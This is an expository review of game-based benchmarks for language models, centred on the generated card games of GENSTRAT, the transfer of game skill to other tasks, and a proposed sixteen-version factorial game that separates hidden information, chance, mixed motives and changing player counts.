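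A collection of different games doesn't give this kind of answer if the games differ in several properties at once. In Kaggle Game Arena, chess has no hidden information, no chance and two players who don't talk. Poker adds hidden cards and a shuffled deck. Werewolf has secret, randomly assigned roles, eight players, teams, elimination and conversation. Eight models played all three games, and they rank as follows.

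| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.02 between chess and poker, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. None of these is statistically significant, because with only eight models the correlation would have to reach about 0.74. Still, chess and Werewolf share the fewest properties but have the most similar rankings, so the number of properties two games share can't explain how similar their rankings are.

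Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strategic play has many sides, which is probably right. But their results can't show which property of a game moved a model up or down, and sometimes a simple habit may be enough to do so. When its opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and raised back only 6% of the time. That is far too cautious for two-player poker, but a player who calculates well might still do it.

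*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a suite of ten games with one overall ranking, in which no game counts for more just because it has more matches. The paper also scores each game on the skills it requires, so designers can see which skills a suite leaves out. These profiles describe how games differ, but they don't change one feature of a game while holding the rest constant.

### Fifty generated card games

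*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that. Its software generates two-player betting games related to Kuhn poker. It randomly chooses the deck, the hands and the order of betting, and adds stages such as auctions, swaps and peeks at an opponent's card. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, can look at one of the opponent's cards with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and loses three points from the final hand for every king.

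The software rejects games that random play shows to be lopsided, too long, or full of stages that almost never happen. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that were as different from one another as possible. They then used simulated play, without any results from language models, to measure each game on five axes:

- *State space* is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
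- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between moves depends on what happens later in the deal.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- *Information* is how much a simple search program gains by taking its own cards into account.
- *Precision* is the cost of a near miss, such as betting one chip too many.

Temporal contingency mattered most. Suppose Ann can bet or wait. If betting is always worth one chip more than waiting, the contingency is low, even if later cards make her winnings vary widely. If betting is better when she wins a later auction and worse when she loses it, the contingency is high, and she has to think about the auction before she chooses.

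Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. They played every deal twice with the seats swapped, and had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were facing. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated each model's strength, *α*, from

*y* = *α*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ + noise

where *y* is the number of chips that model *i* gained minus the number that model *j* gained. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were so close behind that their order is uncertain. The weakest was Llama 3.3 70B at −2.56, two chips below the next model.

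The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 chips, or 1.7 times as wide, on the eight most complex. Part of that increase comes from how the team chose and scored the games. The complexity score combines the five axes using weights fitted to the models' own results, so games that happened to separate the models tend to score higher. When the team instead took the eight games with the most temporal contingency, measured without using any model's results, the gap was 5.2 chips. More complex games can also have higher stakes. After dividing each game's results by the spread of payoffs under random play, the gap was 1.35 times as wide, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.50. This is the fairest figure of the three, but it depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, and the team doesn't claim to know the order of the top six models on the hardest games.

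The top six models' lead over the weakest three was 1.9 chips larger in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least. The lead grew by 1.7 chips with state space and by less with information, and it shrank as the choice of opponent mattered more. Shadarevian and colleagues infer that reasoning about the opponent doesn't help yet. But a model that plays one deal with no memory has almost no way to learn about its opponent. In a separate test against written programs, telling a model the program's strategy gained it about 0.72 chips a game. On five games that the team could solve, GPT-5.4 gained about as much as possible from its opponents' weaknesses when it was told about them, compared with 81% when it wasn't.

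The team also computed equilibrium play for 27 of the 50 games. The five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. As Kuhn poker shows, breaking even with an equilibrium player doesn't prove that an agent bluffs at the right rate. So the team gave the models the same prompt ten times at points where an equilibrium player would vary its move. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. If it otherwise played the equilibrium, though, an opponent who knew how rarely it varied its moves could win only about 0.02 chips a deal from it.

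The most useful result comes from six new games the team built outside the original 50: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation. Ten models played them, and their combined results correlated at 0.95 with the original card-game ranking but at only 0.72 with LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. With the LMArena scores held constant, the card-game ranking still correlated with the new games at 0.90, although the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00 because there were so few models. No single new game correlated with the card-game ranking as well as the six combined, and one reached only 0.66, which is a good argument for using several games.

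GENSTRAT, though, tests the four properties less fully than it might seem to. No game has more than two players, and every tournament game has opposed payoffs, hidden cards and a shuffled deck. The results therefore show what happens when a game has more or less of some kinds of difficulty, but not what happens when hidden information or chance is absent. The market and the negotiation have mixed motives, but they also differ from the card games in many other ways.

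### Properties that matter only together

Varying one property at a time has a weakness of its own, and the stone game shows it. Ann moves first and wins if she leaves three stones. The pile holds either four stones every time, or four or five with equal odds, and Ann either sees it or doesn't. Ben always sees it. Her chance of winning against good play is:

| | Pile is always four | Pile is four or five at random |
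|---|---|---|
| Ann sees the pile | 1 | 1 |
| Ann doesn't see the pile | 1 | 1/2 |

A researcher who started in the top left corner and added only chance would see no effect, because Ann can look at the pile. Adding only hidden information would also have no effect, because she soon learns that the pile is always four. The researcher would conclude that neither property matters, even though together they make Ann lose half her games.

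Varied opponents can replace the random deal as the source of uncertainty. If each new opponent fills the pile in secret and has a different habit, Ann has to guess what the pile contains. Similarly, blind agents could win many of SMAC's fixed StarCraft battles but failed when SMACv2 randomized them.

The effect of adding a player also depends on the payoffs. Adding a third player to a two-player zero-sum game removes the guarantee that an equilibrium policy offers, but Bach or Stravinsky lacks that guarantee even with two players because it is not zero-sum.

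Defenders of complex games are right that difficulties can multiply when combined, but a test doesn't need to put them all in one enormous game. Researchers can combine properties in a small game, as long as they also test versions without some of them.

### Games that models have solved or remember

A fixed game stops being a useful test once the best agents all play it almost perfectly. Nim and tic-tac-toe have reached that point, and some of the generated games are close to it. On the easiest third of the solved GENSTRAT games, the leading models played perfect moves 98% of the time, so those games hardly distinguish between them.

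A game can become too easy even if it's kept secret. Huang and Xiao wrote a small dungeon game and had coding agents write programs to play it. They never published the game, so the agents couldn't have memorized it. Claude Opus 4.8's programs cleared 39% of the test dungeons, Claude Fable 5's cleared 85%, and GPT-6 Astra's cleared 98%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to improve.

A generator can keep producing harder games, but the examiner then has no solution to measure the models against. Most of the GENSTRAT games that the team didn't solve are too large to solve on one machine, and these include the games that separate the models best. On those games, models can be ranked only through matches against each other.

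A model might also do well at poker because it has read a great deal about it, and Shadarevian and colleagues looked for signs of this. If their models were relying on what they had read, the usual ranking should have been clearest in games resembling Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. After they accounted for the five axes, resemblance to those games predicted nothing. Without that adjustment, the leading models' advantage grew as the games became less like poker.

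In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use ten published strategy board games, an approach between using one commercial game and generating a stream of new ones. In these games, which include Splendor, Azul, Carcassonne and Brass: Birmingham, players invest over many turns and compete for the same resources. Over 480 three-player matches, they tested 12 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Each combination's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of.

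A ranking based on nine of the games correctly predicted which of two combinations would do better in the tenth game 84% of the time. So skill carries over within this family, though not perfectly. GPT-5.6 Terra beat 75% of its opponents across Century, Brass and Ark Nova, but only 37% across Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne.

Zhang and colleagues also rated every game from 0 to 2 on six features, including hidden information. Qwen3.8-Max, run in its maker's own harness, beat 85% of its opponents in the four games that depend heavily on spatial planning and have no private cards or goals, compared with 60% in the other six. It did much worse in Brass and Ark Nova, which need as much spatial planning but have private holdings. That would fit a weakness with hidden information, but Brass and Ark Nova are also among the most complicated games in the set, and ten games are too few to separate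 the effects of six features that vary together.

The harness also matters. In six matched Splendor scenarios, Qwen3.8-Max beat 33% of its opponents with one harness and 92% with another. The difference isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is large enough that a low score may have little to do with the model's reasoning.

Eurogames are harder to exhaust than Nim, and people already know they are good games. But they have published rulebooks and plenty of strategy advice, some of which a model may have memorized. The main matches also always have three players, who never talk or leave the game.

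### Does skill at games carry over to other tasks?

Some researchers train language models on games, hoping to improve their general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models through self-play on zero-sum text games, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. Later papers credit it with showing that the training transferred. *Stratagem* (2026) found that training on several games beat training on any single game on six of nine benchmarks outside games.

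In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from a search program's choices. Its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Results varied among other models and depended on whether the model reasoned at length before answering. The paper describes its conclusion as conditional.

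These gains could come from practice at games or simply from more training on written reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help to separate the two in *GameSmith*. They used language models to write 26 new zero-sum games, had a larger model play them against itself, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the larger model's reasoning and moves. They also trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on other material, and tested them all on 13 benchmarks outside games.

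| Training | Average score on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| The three games from *SPIRAL*, same amount of text | 60.6 |
| Reasoning unrelated to games, same teacher and budget | 60.8 |
| *GameSmith*'s games | 62.5 |
| *GameSmith*'s games, then reinforcement learning by self-play | 64.9 |

Training on the new games added 17 points, but ordinary reasoning text from the same teacher added 15.3. On this evidence, games are a good source of training text, but only a small part of the benefit is specific to games. The last row includes an extra stage of training, so it isn't a fair comparison with the ordinary text. Li and colleagues also found that the benefit grew with the number of families of games, which supports using many games rather than one, at least for training. Every game in *GameSmith* has two players with opposed payoffs, even those about negotiating over resources,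 so these results don't show the effect of practising cooperation or deals that benefit both sides.

Using games to rank models requires evidence that a model's rank in games predicts how well it does at other tasks. The GENSTRAT ranking correlates with LMArena at 0.75, and Duffy and colleagues found 0.65 for Diplomacy, but models that do well at one task tend to do well at most others, so some correlation is expected. GENSTRAT's ranking predicted results in new games better than LMArena's did. None of these studies tested whether it would also better predict performance at work such as negotiating a purchase.

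The contract negotiation comes nearest, although it is still a game. Stronger card players earned more for themselves in it (rank correlation 0.82), but their card-game rank was less closely related to how much value the two sides created together (0.54). We might expect this from a ranking based on games in which one player can gain only at the other's expense.

### A design with sixteen versions

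Researchers could separate the four properties with a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. With two settings for each property, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the game. Suppose players take turns visiting five apple trees and pick as much as they like, and a tree that they strip bare grows back slowly. The rules have four switches:

| Property | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
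| Hidden information | Everyone sees every tree | Players see only the tree they are visiting |
| Chance | Trees grow back by a fixed rule | Dice decide how fast trees grow back |
| Mixed motives | Each turn, players score the apples they pick minus the average picked by the others | Players score the apples they pick |
| Changing number of players | Four players throughout | Players leave and join, with four present on average |

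With *n* players, each apple gives its picker one point and takes 1/(*n* − 1) of a point from each other player, so the scores always add up to zero. Without the subtraction, everyone gains if the group leaves enough apples for the trees to recover, but each player is tempted to take more.

Turning on one property could easily change another. If players came and went at random, changing their number would also add chance, so the rules should list when players arrive and leave. Players take turns because simultaneous moves would add hidden information even to the versions meant to have none. The same varied set of unfamiliar agents should fill the other seats in all sixteen versions. Otherwise, hidden information may have no effect in the versions without dice, as in the stone game.

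Raw scores aren't comparable between versions, so researchers would measure each model's strength relative to the others, scaled as in GENSTRAT. The effect of hidden information on a model is then

effect = (average strength in the 8 versions with it) − (average strength in the 8 versions without it)

To see whether hidden information matters more when there is chance, researchers would calculate its effect separately for the versions of the game with dice and those without, and compare the two. The same data would give the effect of each property and of every combination of properties.

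This design needs relatively few games because every game counts towards all four comparisons. Testing one basic version and four others that each add a single property would take two and a half times as many games to measure each effect equally precisely, and it would miss combinations like the one in the stone game.

Twelve models playing 1,000 games of each version would still need 192,000 games, almost five times as many as the GENSTRAT tournament. The scheduler in Lanctot's paper saved about 62% of the games in that suite by assigning matches to pairs of models whose ranking was still uncertain. Running a well-chosen half of the versions would also save money, but it would mix together the effects of different pairs of properties.

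Before testing language models, researchers should run an agent that can't see the game through every version, as Ellis and colleagues did with StarCraft battles, and change the game if that agent does as well as one that can see it. If the models later finish in the same order in all sixteen versions, the four properties don't distinguish between them, and researchers might as well use the cheapest version.

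Even a clear result could be specific to the apple-tree game, so researchers would need to repeat the design with several basic games. Shadarevian and colleagues' engine would be a sensible place to start, since it already produces card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, but someone would first have to extend it to support more players.
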